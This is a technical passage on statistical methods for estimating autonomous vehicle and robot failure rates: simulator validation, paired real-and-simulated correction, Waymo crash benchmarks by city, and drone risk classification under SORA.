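A simulator can reproduce ordinary driving well and still get crashes badly wrong. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, trained a neural network to predict each vehicle's next acceleration and then modelled how far drivers depart from the prediction. With the usual bell curve for these departures, simulated human drivers covered 35.3 million miles without a crash. At the real rate of about 2 per million miles, they should have had about 70. The researchers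 then tried a curve with a heavier tail:

$$P(|\text{departure}|>s)=\left(1+\frac{s}{a}\right)^{1/k}$$

Here *s* is measured in predicted standard deviations, *a* is positive and *k* is negative. This curve gave 3.1 crashes per million miles, which is statistically consistent with the real rate.

The comparison may be unfair to the bell curve, which underestimated how often departures exceeded five standard deviations by an average factor of 71,000. For a standard bell curve, this implies that about 4% of real departures were that large, which is the maximum possible for any distribution with the predicted spread. So the network probably predicted too small a spread, and a wider bell curve would have done better. Still, the 70 missing crashes show why developers should check a simulator against crash rates as well as average speeds and gaps.

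The number of simulated people and vehicles also affects the estimate. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) points out that some simulators don't add new vehicles as a long run continues. As the roads empty, there are fewer chances to collide, so the safety scores improve.

Matched trials can't reveal whether a simulator produces conditions at the wrong frequencies, because the simulated and real runs in each trial take place in the same conditions. Suppose the delivery robot fails in 2% of dry deliveries and 20% of rainy ones, both in the simulator and in reality. If it rains in 10% of simulated deliveries, the simulated failure rate is 3.8%. If it rains in 30% of real ones, the true rate is 7.4%. The estimate would be about half the true rate even if the two runs agreed in every matched trial.

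Only counts from the deployment can reveal this error, and some tests don't use any. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software, for adding up failures in ordinary and critical test cases without explaining how the mix of cases relates to real-world frequencies. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in its simulated scenarios with real records, but its generator receives the real mix as an input, so part of the agreement comes from that input.

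### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

If the conditions have the right frequencies, a few paired trials can correct the other errors. Suppose the delivery robot fails in 4% of 10,000 simulated runs. The developer then runs 100 more trials both in the simulator and on the street. The real robot fails 9 times and the simulated one 5 times, so the simulator's failure rate is 4 percentage points too low in these trials. Adding this difference to the large simulation gives the corrected estimate:

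$$4\%+(9\%-5\%)=8\%$$

The uncertainty depends on whether the real and simulated robots fail in the same trials. The table gives approximate 95% intervals.

| Simulated failures that the real robot shared | Pairs that disagree | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 5 | 4 | 8% | 4.1% to 11.9% |
| 3 of 5 | 8 | 8% | 2.5% to 13.5% |
| None | 14 | 8% | 0.7% to 15.3% |
| Real trials alone, no simulator | – | 9% | 3.4% to 14.6% |

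If the real and simulated robots never fail in the same trial, the correction gives a wider interval than the 100 real trials alone. With these totals, the simulator helps only if the real robot shares at least three of its five failures.

Running more simulations hardly narrows the margin. When the robots share all five failures, increasing the simulated runs from 10,000 to a million would narrow it from 3.86 points to 3.84, whereas using 400 pairs with the same pattern of failures would narrow it to about 2 points.

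Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, avoid most of the loss from a poor simulator by giving it less weight. With the best weight, the variance of their estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\rho^2\right)$$

where *F* is the real result, *n* is the number of pairs, *k* is the number of extra simulated runs, and ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. In the table's first row, ρ is about 0.73, and the 100 pairs are worth about 210 real trials. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth only about 110.

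Pairs of real and simulated trials can be hard to obtain, because a tester can't always recreate a real street in a simulator. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict real results from other data, such as simulations, older software or another city, then corrects its predictions with real trials held out of training. In tests on driving and robot manipulation, this cut the variance of the estimate by up to 38.4%, as much as running 62% more real trials would. The network's training data can come from anywhere, but the estimate is unbiased only if the scenarios used to calculate it come from the target deployment.

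### A test on a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied paired correction to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital model of each from a photograph. They scored each trial from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success.

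The researchers first tested how well a program trained to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. Each pair consisted of the real arm's average score for one object, over five starting positions, and the simulator's average score for the same object. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulated objects, the 90% interval for the average score was 0.160 wide, versus 0.187 from the real trials alone. By the researchers' measure, matching the narrower interval without the simulator would have taken over 25% more real testing.

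The second program was π₀, a general-purpose robot model that the researchers had further trained on seven objects. With four starting positions, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59, and the method reduced the number of real trials needed by over 20%. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the real arm's average score rose to 0.983, the correlation fell to about zero, and the simulator no longer reduced the number of real trials needed.

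This result matters for safety testing because a machine ready for release should succeed nearly every time. Its real-world results then vary little, which leaves little variation for a simulator to predict, and the few remaining failures may have causes that the simulator doesn't represent.

The method's intervals are guaranteed to be valid for any number of trials if the real and simulated objects come from the same distribution. The experiments met this condition only approximately. The extra simulated objects came from an online collection, and with four starting positions π₀ scored 0.77 on them, compared with 0.82 on digital copies of the real objects. The correction can't remove this difference, which would lower the estimate for the real arm from about 0.83 to 0.78 only because the extra objects were harder.

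### Betting on the next real result

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators without needing pairs. It tests every possible failure rate by betting imaginary money against it.

Suppose the tester is checking a candidate failure rate of 20%. The tester starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the robot will succeed. At fair odds, a cautious bet gains 10% after each success and loses 40% after each failure. If the true rate is 20%, no betting strategy has an expected profit, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The tester can therefore reject the candidate rate once the money reaches 20 units. The rates the tester doesn't reject form a 95% interval.

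The cautious bet needs 32 successes in a row to reject a rate of 20%. A bolder one, which gains 20% or loses 80%, needs only 17. Simulators help the tester decide how boldly to bet. The method starts with a bank of simulators, each of which predicts an average result and a spread. After every real trial, it gives more weight to the simulators that predicted the result well. Inaccurate simulators lead to worse bets and a wider interval, but the guarantee still holds if the real trials are independent draws from the deployment. Because the test is sequential, the tester may check the results after every trial and stop at any time.

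*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) introduced an earlier method that uses bets to weight the real results and combine them into a single estimate. That estimate is more accurate than a plain average only if the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of the bias they add. The newer method avoids this trade-off by producing an interval instead.

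Chen and Weng tested three robots:

- A Unitree G1 humanoid followed joystick commands, and they measured its errors in speed and turning.
- A wheeled robot with an arm located small reflective targets, as a substitute for putting pegs in holes. The data came from 48 earlier runs published by NIST, the US standards agency.
- A four-legged Unitree Go2 took blows from a swinging 500-gram steel ball, and they measured how far each blow moved it.

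Across these tests and artificial data, the intervals were on average 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods. With 30 or fewer real trials, they were about 32% narrower, a reduction that would normally require about twice as many trials. The average excludes Badithela and colleagues' method, which could be applied only to the humanoid. The "simulators" for the other two robots were artificial probability distributions rather than models of the machines, so much of the gain there must come from better betting.

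### Simulation-gap functions

Another approach is to measure how wrong a model can be in each situation and design the robot's controller to tolerate the error. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, did this for a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot. They compared a simple mathematical model with a detailed simulator that includes random disturbances:

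1. They chose a dense grid of positions and directions.
2. At each point, for every possible command, they ran the model once and the simulator 1,000 times for a hundredth of a second.
3. They fitted a function that stays above the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average.
4. They added margins for the finite number of runs and for the points between those on the grid.
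5. They designed a controller that reaches its target as long as the difference stays within this limit.

A controller from their earlier method, which ignored the random disturbances, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, though by the rule of three its true collision rate could still be as high as 0.3%.

The guarantee holds with about 96% probability and covers only the robot's average path, not every run. It assumes that the random disturbances have limited variance and that small changes in position never cause sudden jumps in behaviour, which is false when a wheel slips off a kerb. The limit is also very loose, since it allows a position error over ten times the distance the robot can travel in one step. The most important weakness is that the method was used to compare two computer models. Assessing the gap between simulation and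 reality would require measurements from a real robot.

In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained controllers for a balancing pole and a small drone, and used random simulated trials to certify a range of starting conditions in which failures were rare. They then tested the controllers on real hardware, where those with a larger certified range also performed better. This suggests that the certified range is useful for choosing between controllers, but the certificate applies only to simulated scenarios.

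### From whole percentages to one in a million

In the robot-arm experiments, average scores fell short of perfect by 2% to 75%. But a decision to release a vehicle may depend on a failure rate of one in a million or lower, and at that level real trials are still needed, even with paired correction or betting.

With paired correction, the developer must show that the real machine almost never fails where the simulated one succeeds. By the rule of three, showing that the probability of such a failure is below one in a million takes three million pairs without one. Betting has the same limit. Against a candidate rate of one in a million, even the boldest fair bet gains only about a millionth of its value after each success, so turning 1 unit into 20 takes three million successes, however good the simulators are.

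None of these papers closes the gap. *Sim2Val* states that rare, extreme results are not its focus. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) notes that methods for estimating averages are inefficient at finding rare failures. It instead uses a simulator to choose the real tests most likely to reveal failures, which can help a developer fix them but doesn't measure how often they occur overall.

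Developers can avoid part of the problem by staging known dangers. Suppose, as before, that a child runs out under a low sun in one delivery in 100,000, and that the 100 paired trials in the table all use a dummy child in that situation. If the real robot also fails in all five trials where the simulated one does, its estimated failure rate in such encounters is 8%, with an interval from 4.1% to 11.9%. Multiplying by the exposure gives 8 collisions per ten million deliveries (interval about 4 to 12).

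The developer has estimated a rate below one in a million from only 100 real trials. But the interval does not account for error in the exposure figure, and the result covers only this danger.

### Checking forecasts against what happened

After release, an analyst can compare the forecasts with events. The basic test is to count how many intervals contain the true value. If a company publishes 95% intervals for 40 deployments, about 38 should contain it. Seven or more misses would happen by chance in only about one in 300 such sets, so that many would suggest that the company's intervals are too narrow.

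Analysts don't know the true rates, so they can only check forecasts against new counts, which also vary by chance. The earlier logs showed 18 encounters with standing water in 12,000 hours. If nothing changes and the encounters are independent, there could easily be between 8 and 32 in the next 12,000 hours. An analyst who expected the new count to fall within the interval for the underlying rate, about 11 to 28, would reject too many good forecasts.

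To test coverage before release, Badithela and colleagues used one simulator in place of the real world. Their own intervals contained the true value as often as they should, but those from the *Sim2Val* method sometimes contained it too rarely, especially with many extra simulated runs. This is a useful check of the statistics, but it can't show whether a simulator resembles a real street.

Coverage alone doesn't show whether a forecast is informative. Suppose school days and other days are equally common, and a robot meets a running child on 50% of school days and 4% of other days, or 27% of days overall. One forecaster gives 27% every day. Another gives 50% on school days and 4% on other days. Both are calibrated, but the second is more useful to an operator deciding when to keep the robot indoors.

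The Brier score, a scoring rule, captures this difference. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the forecasters score about 0.20 and 0.14. The score is of little use for very rare events, because if no collision occurs, forecasts of one in a million and one in 100,000 get almost identical scores.

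The simplest test for collisions is to compare the predicted and observed totals. Suppose a developer predicts 2 collisions per million hours, and the fleet has 9 in its first 1.5 million hours. The forecast implied 3, and if it were correct, 9 or more would occur in only about one in 260 such periods. The developer should then compare the number of dangerous encounters with its forecast. If there were three times as many as expected, the exposure estimate was too low. If the number matched the forecast, the robot failed more often per encounter than the tests suggested.

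The most convincing evidence would be a forecast that a developer published before release and later compared with field data. None of the simulation papers discussed here reports one. Chen, Huang and colleagues compared their simulated crashes with already known rates, and the Michigan researchers who tested Autoware had tuned their simulated drivers to match local crash records. A simulator can pass such checks and still fail to predict what a new vehicle will do in a new place. Operators also change the deployment in response to danger, as Waymo did when it kept its cars away from flood-prone roads. A fair comparison would therefore apply the forecast rates to the hours and places the cars actually drove.

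### Near-misses as a substitute for collisions

Collisions may be so rare that testing a forecast against them would take years, but near-misses are more common. One way to define a near-miss is by post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. *RADE* counts values below 0.4 seconds as near-misses. In its simulator, the density of these values rose from 0.030 at the low risk setting to 0.064 at the high one.

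Suppose a fleet averages one collision every ten years and 1,000 near-misses for every collision. It will have about 100 near-misses in a year, enough to estimate their rate to within 20%. To convert this into a collision rate, the analyst must assume that the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1.

A software update can change the ratio of near-misses to collisions. If the new version passes closer to people but brakes more reliably, near-misses may double while collisions fall. The ratio also differs between dangers. A robot that detects children late may narrowly miss many before it hits one, but a robot that can't detect a flooded kerb may drive off the first time it meets one. Near-misses are therefore most useful for comparing similar deployments of the same software version, and an analyst should estimate a separate ratio for each danger. Estimating a ratio requires some real collisions, even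 if only minor ones, so near-misses can't validate a forecast for a type of crash that has never happened.

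## Does an estimate made in one place hold in another?

Human crash rates give a first idea of how much places differ. *Not All Miles are Equal*, Waymo's 2026 summary of two studies, compares the 50 most populous urban areas in the United States. On surface streets (roads other than freeways), drivers in Memphis had 8.4 times as many fatal crashes per mile as drivers in Boston. Using the national average would overstate Boston's rate about threefold and understate Memphis's by about the same factor. Across all 50 areas, the fatal crash rate on surface streets was 2.3 times the rate on freeways.

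Crash rates also depend on the time of day. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined crash records with hourly traffic volumes for the counties around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times on weekends. Only 1.5% of human driving happens in those hours, so they hardly affect a yearly average. The share for Waymo's robotaxis is about four times as large. Comparing them with the county average would therefore compare them with people who drive more at hours when crash rates are lower.

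### Matching human miles to robotaxi miles

*Dynamic Benchmarks*, by Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), introduced a correction. It estimates how often human drivers would crash if they drove in the same places as the robotaxis:

1. The researchers divided San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa (Phoenix) counties into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres.
2. For each cell, they divided the number of cars in police-reported crashes on surface streets by the miles people drove there.
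3. They worked out what share of Waymo's driverless miles fell in each cell, using 21.9 million miles in all.
4. They averaged the human crash rates of the cells, with Waymo's shares as the weights.

In symbols, the benchmark is

$$\sum_s \frac{m_s}{M}\cdot\frac{c_s}{h_s}$$

where *m_s* is Waymo's mileage in cell *s*, *M* is its total mileage, *c_s* is the number of human-driven cars that crashed in the cell, and *h_s* is the human mileage there.

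Suppose people do 80% of their driving in quiet cells, where they have 4 crashes per million miles, and 20% in busy cells, where they have 12. Their average is 5.6. A robotaxi fleet that splits its miles evenly between quiet and busy cells should be compared with a benchmark of 8, which is 43% higher.

The real corrections were of similar size. The human benchmark rose from 5.86 to 8.08 crashes per million miles in San Francisco and from 4.31 to 4.91 in Phoenix. In Los Angeles it rose by 21%. A separate correction for time of day added 7% in San Francisco. When Scanlon and colleagues later corrected for place, hour and day together, the benchmark rose by 41% to 71%, depending on crash severity.

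The correction also changed as the service grew. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with fewer human crashes than the rest of the city, and the corrected benchmark was below the city average. The benchmark rose above the average as the cars spread to the busier north-east. In Arizona, an early fleet that drove only in the suburb of Chandler needed a correction of 1%, while the later fleet that covered more of Phoenix needed 14%. So a crash rate measured in a company's first district may be too low for the rest of the city.

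Chen and colleagues acknowledge that streets within one cell can differ in ways their data don't show. They also had no data on how many miles humans drove in each type of weather, so they couldn't correct for rain or fog.

### Checks from outside Waymo

Both corrections come from Waymo researchers, and a higher human benchmark makes the company's record look better. The corrections are reasonable, and Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat the location correction, but independent checks are still valuable.

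The most thorough estimate comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same urban areas.

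According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means little because it covers so few miles. Collision Repair Mag reports about 555,000, in which an average human driver would have had about two crashes.

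The San Francisco figure may understate Waymo's advantage, because Teoh and colleagues didn't correct for where in the urban area or at what hour the cars drove. If Chen and colleagues' 38% location correction applied, Waymo's rate would be 53% lower instead of 35% lower.

Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons, because they have nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless cars in reported crashes had no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of those with driverless cars and 66% of those with human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the 28% to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in its car, and that its rate of crashes with an airbag deployment is 82% below the human benchmark, the same reduction as for injury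 crashes. This is a good reply about crash rates.

Nobody can make such a check for robotaxi companies other than Waymo, because the others don't publish enough mileage data. They must report their crashes but not their miles.

### Human crash rates are a poor guide to robotaxi crash rates

Waymo's record to June 2026 shows that the percentage by which its robotaxis reduce crashes, compared with human drivers, varies greatly from city to city. A developer therefore can't reliably forecast the crash rate in a new city from the human rate there alone. The human rates below include the correction for location.

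| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 0.56 | 29% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 0.86 | 35% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 0.52 | 16% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 0.81 | 13% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 0.67 | 10% |

The human rate in San Francisco is 3.4 times the rate in Phoenix, but Waymo's is only 1.2 times as high. A forecaster who assumed that Waymo's rate would be the same percentage of the human rate in San Francisco as in Phoenix would have predicted 1.9 injury crashes per million miles, nearly three times the actual 0.67. Assuming Waymo's Phoenix rate of 0.56 would have been much closer. That assumption also does better for Austin and Atlanta, though not for Los Angeles, but the Austin and Atlanta figures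 come from only about 11 and 7 crashes.

One likely reason is that a human crash rate depends on both how often dangerous conditions arise and how badly local people drive. Drunk driving and speeding raise the human rate. A robotaxi doesn't drive drunk, though it still encounters drunk drivers. Jang's comparison of crash types fits this explanation. Single-vehicle crashes made up only 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones, depending on which crashes Jang counted. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. A city where people often drive into lamp posts will have a high human crash rate, but that rate is a poor guide to how a robotaxi would do there.

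The 8.4-fold gap between Memphis and Boston therefore doesn't measure how much more dangerous Memphis would be for a driverless car. A developer needs to know how often each city has particular conditions, such as red-light running or pedestrians crossing unlit roads.

### What a company can learn before release

A city's driverless crash record can't justify starting driverless service there, because the record doesn't exist until after service starts. Waymo judges whether a version is "safe enough" before release, using a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence), and later uses crash records to check that judgement. Good records also build confidence, as Waymo argues, that the same process will work in new areas, but the process must still include finding out what is different about each area.

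Even after release, a local record takes time to become informative. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in its first 8.6 million miles in Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, so robotaxis no safer than human drivers would still have had a 15% chance of having none.

Companies usually begin in a new city with a human driving. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Waymo was testing in Philadelphia but not yet offering driverless rides. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Waymo would begin in Tokyo by collecting data on trips with human drivers. These drives let a company map the roads and count local dangers. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars use only roads the company has already mapped, so mapping must come before the service.

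Supervised driving measures common dangers better than rare ones. In a million miles, a fleet would meet a condition that occurs once per 100,000 miles about ten times, and the 95% interval for ten encounters runs from about 5 to 18 per million miles. A condition that occurs once per ten million miles would probably not appear. The human supervisor also prevents some of the failures the company wants to count, so someone has to judge what the car would have done without intervention.

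Records of fatal crashes involving human drivers can supply some of the missing rare cases, because police collect them for years before any robotaxi arrives. In the Waymo study *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler and simulated what Waymo's software would have done. Claims Journal (2021) reports that the study covered 72 crashes between 2008 and 2017, 20 of which involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

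Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports 91 simulations. In 52, the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond, and it avoided 82% of the crashes. Claims Journal reports that the software failed to avoid or soften a crash only when another vehicle struck its car from behind.

The 39 responses are more informative than the 52 successes, which Waymo attributes to the software's competent driving and obedience to traffic rules. In one reconstructed crash, for example, the original driver was speeding and ran a red light. Any car that obeys speed limits and traffic lights would avoid many such crashes. Even if the 52 cases were a random sample of such situations, the rule of three would only put the failure rate below about 6%.

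The replays also leave out several kinds of danger. SlashGear's *Waymo Recreated Fatal Crashes Putting Its Software At The Wheel* quotes Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, saying that the study excluded crashes outside the software's operating domain at the time. A company that later extends the domain, for instance to faster roads, would have to replay the crashes that now fall within it. More importantly, the cases come from human mistakes, so they can't reveal situations that people handle easily and software doesn't, such as the stopped school buses that later caused trouble for Waymo. And once the simulated car departs from what the original driver did, nobody knows how the other people in the crash would have reacted.

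### Predicting crash rates in Miami, Boston and Denver

Insurers face the same problem as developers, since they must set a price before a robotaxi service has any local record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) used Waymo's crashes in four cities to predict its crash rate in three others. The data cover 648 crashes and about 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. They include minor crashes, so the rates are much higher than the injury rates above.

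The model is

$$\log\lambda=\beta_0+x\beta+\alpha_{\text{city}}+\gamma_{\text{version}}+\delta_{\text{city, version}}$$

Here λ is the crash rate and β₀ sets the overall level. The term *xβ* covers known features of the city, such as intersection density and how often it rains. The remaining terms allow the crash rate to be higher or lower than expected for each city, each software version and each combination of the two.

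The main difficulty is how much to trust a city's own record when it is short. If we ignore the features and the software versions, the model combines the city's own rate with the average of all cities, giving the city's own rate a weight of about

$$Z=\frac{Nt^2}{Nt^2+1}$$

*N* is the number of crashes in the city, and *t* measures how much cities differ. At *t* = 0.5, a typical city is above or below the average by a factor of about 1.6. Four crashes then give a weight of 0.5, and 36 crashes give 0.9. Suppose the average is 5 crashes per million miles and a new city has had 10 per million so far. The estimate for that city is 7.1 after four crashes and 9.3 after 36. (The weights apply to the logarithms of the rates.)

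By this formula, even Austin's 74 crashes would deserve a weight of 0.95. Jang's own weights are far lower:

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Crashes predicted from the other three cities' combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 180 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 345 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 132 |
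| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 39 |

The weights in the table come from an older actuarial formula, miles / (miles + *K*). *K* depends on how much the crash rate varies within a city relative to how much it varies between cities, and here it is about 56 million miles. The formula with *N* assumes that only chance makes the count vary within a city. Jang instead measured how much each city's rate varied between software versions and quarters, and found much more variation than chance would explain. If the rate is that unstable, a city's past record is a weaker guide to its future rate.

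Some of this instability may come from poor guesses about mileage, which would make the software versions look more different than they are. About 99% of the crash reports list the same version, and the public data don't show how many miles each version drove.

The city rates have a similar problem, because Jang had to estimate each city's miles from its share of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025. This gives too many miles to Phoenix, the oldest service. Waymo's later totals imply that Phoenix had about 26% of the four cities' miles in the first half of 2026, compared with the 40% Jang assumed, and that Austin had 11% rather than 6%. With these newer shares, the crash rates would range only from 4.5 in Phoenix to 7.0 in San Francisco. The true rates for Jang's period probably lie between the two sets of figures, so the cities differ less than the table suggests.

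To predict a city with no record, the model also needs to know which served cities it resembles. Jang trained a neural network on roads, population and past crashes in 5,239 small areas across seven cities, so that areas with similar human crash rates would get similar descriptions. The new city's effect then follows the distribution

$$\alpha_{\text{new}}\sim N\left(s^{T}S^{-1}\alpha,\ \sigma^2\left(1-s^{T}S^{-1}s\right)\right)$$

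where *s* lists the new city's similarity to each served city, *S* holds the similarities among the served cities, α holds their effects, and σ is the typical size of a city effect. The more the new city resembles the served ones, the more it borrows from them and the smaller the variance.

| New city | Most similar served city | Predicted crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
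| Miami | San Francisco | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |
| Boston | San Francisco | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Denver | Austin | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |

All three predictions are well below 2.90, the lowest rate among the four served cities, apparently because the formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. That effect multiplies the rate by about 6 for the version involved in nearly all the crashes. Including it would raise the predictions to about 4.2 for Miami, 7.2 for Boston and 6.0 for Denver, which are much more plausible.

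The intervals would still be very wide. The upper end of Miami's interval is about 250 times the lower end, so it would hardly help anyone decide whether to allow a service there. The choice of similar cities is also open to question. Boston and Denver have snowy winters, but their closest matches are San Francisco and Austin, and the model's weather data cover only rain and fog.

Jang tested the approach by leaving out each served city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the actual number of crashes, so scores closer to zero are better. Predictions made from the exact rate in every city would have scored about −14 in total.

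| Model | Total score |
|---|---|
| One rate for all cities | −133.2 |
| Separate city effects, no use of similarity | −28.2 |
| Similarity in human crash rates | −29.6 |
| Similarity learned by the neural network | −30.2 |
| Similarity in basic city features | −30.2 |

The model that assumed one crash rate for all cities did badly, mostly because it predicted 345 crashes in Phoenix instead of 134. Part of that error may come from the mileage estimates. Using similarity between cities brought no improvement. Jang notes that the ranking of the last four models changed when the calculation was repeated with different random numbers.

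Four cities are too few to settle whether similarity helps. In Jang's simulations, a test needed about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of favouring the neural network over basic city features, even when the network's similarities were correct by design. More miles in the same four cities wouldn't solve this, because the test needs more examples of how cities differ. Waymo has since expanded to other cities, so a larger test may soon be possible if the company publishes its mileage there.

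### Reweighting old results for a new place

A developer who knows how often each condition occurs in the new place can reweight the old results. As in importance sampling, each result's weight is the condition's probability in the new place divided by its probability in the old one. If the delivery robot that fails more often in rain moves from a town with rain in 10% of deliveries to one with rain in 30%, each rainy result gets a weight of 3 and each dry one a weight of 0.78. This raises the estimated failure rate from 3.8% to 7.4%.

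Reweighting can't account for conditions that were absent from the old place. Suppose 5% of deliveries in the new town are in snow, and the robot has never operated in snow. Calculating the weight for snow would require dividing by zero. If the robot fails in 7.4% of the other deliveries, its overall failure rate could be anything from 7% (if it never fails in snow) to 12% (if it always does). Waymo acknowledges that its own record contains no appreciable snowfall for either its cars or the human drivers.

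A little data on snow gives only a rough estimate. If the old records contain ten snowy deliveries with one failure, the 95% interval for the failure rate in snow runs from 0.3% to 45%. Reweighting would give those ten deliveries a lot of influence over the result.

The method also assumes that the robot fails equally often in the same condition in both towns. "Rain" may mean drizzle in one town and cloudbursts in the other. Dividing rain into finer categories makes the assumption more plausible, but leaves fewer results in each.

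### Testing whether two sets of road data differ

Before reweighting, a developer can check whether the conditions in two places differ enough to need it. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this, developed using driving logs from autonomous cars. A neural network compresses each short scene into 64 numbers, and a second program predicts which of two data sets the scene came from. An accuracy of 50% means the test has detected no difference, and the further the accuracy rises above that, the more the data sets differ.

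The researchers applied the test to about 177,000 scenes in which another vehicle cut in. They kept the driving software the same in each comparison so that any difference would mainly reflect the surroundings. The program was correct 53.4% of the time when comparing different weeks in one region, and 66.5% when comparing different regions in the same week. Conditions therefore differed far more between regions than between weeks. The test could also point to causes of the weekly differences, such as roadworks, more U-turns and large vehicles cutting in.

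A detectable difference in conditions may not change a safety measure much. Lu and colleagues found that driving was uncomfortable in 6.24% of scenes in one week and 6.08% in the other. Conditions had changed between the two weeks, but mostly in ways that had little effect on comfort.

Reweighting worked well where the measure did change. In a broader set of scenes, the share with discomfort rose from 1.10% on one day to 1.18% two days later. The first day's figure would have been 6.5% too low as an estimate for the later day, and reweighting cut the error to about 1%.

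But these successes all came from reweighting between different days or weeks. The method reweights only moderate differences, up to an accuracy of about 60%, and the regions differed by more than that. So the experiments don't show that reweighting works for a move to a new region, which is when a developer would need it most. They also measured discomfort, which is thousands of times more common than a serious crash.

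A small difference in conditions can matter greatly when a danger is rare. Suppose two towns are identical, except that a child runs into the road in one scene in 10,000 in the old town and one in 1,000 in the new one. Even the best possible program could correctly guess which town a scene came from only 50.05% of the time, and the method would ignore a difference that small. But if the car handled children equally well in both towns, collisions with running children would be ten times as frequent in the new one.

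## How do aviation authorities estimate the danger of a particular operation?

When an operator asks an authority to approve drone flights over a town, neither usually has accident records for flights there. European authorities instead put each operation into a risk class based on the drone's size and speed, the number of people below and the type of airspace. The class determines how much evidence of safety the operator has to provide. Engineers can estimate the danger of collisions between aircraft in more detail by simulating them, because radar records show how aircraft behave near each other.

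### From a place to a class

European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, published the current version, 2.5, as *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). Staff from drone companies such as Wing and Zipline helped write the method. The text that applies in the European Union is in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), published by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency.

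SORA's targets protect people who have no part in the flight. On the ground, the target is fewer than one death per million flight hours. In the air, it is fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours where pilots avoid each other mostly by sight, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates them. *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document on drones that fly away, converts the air targets into deaths. If a small aeroplane carries 5 people and an airliner 500, both allow 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per flight hour.

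The main steps are:

1. The operator looks up a ground risk class from 1 to 10, using the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density in the area where it could come down.
2. The operator subtracts points for precautions. Shelter for the people below earns up to two points, limits on where and when the drone flies up to two, observing the ground one, and a softer impact (for example, with a parachute) up to two. Each point should represent a risk reduction of about 90%.
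3. The type of airspace gives an air risk class from a (almost no crewed aircraft) to d (many). Operators can lower it, for instance by flying only at quiet times.
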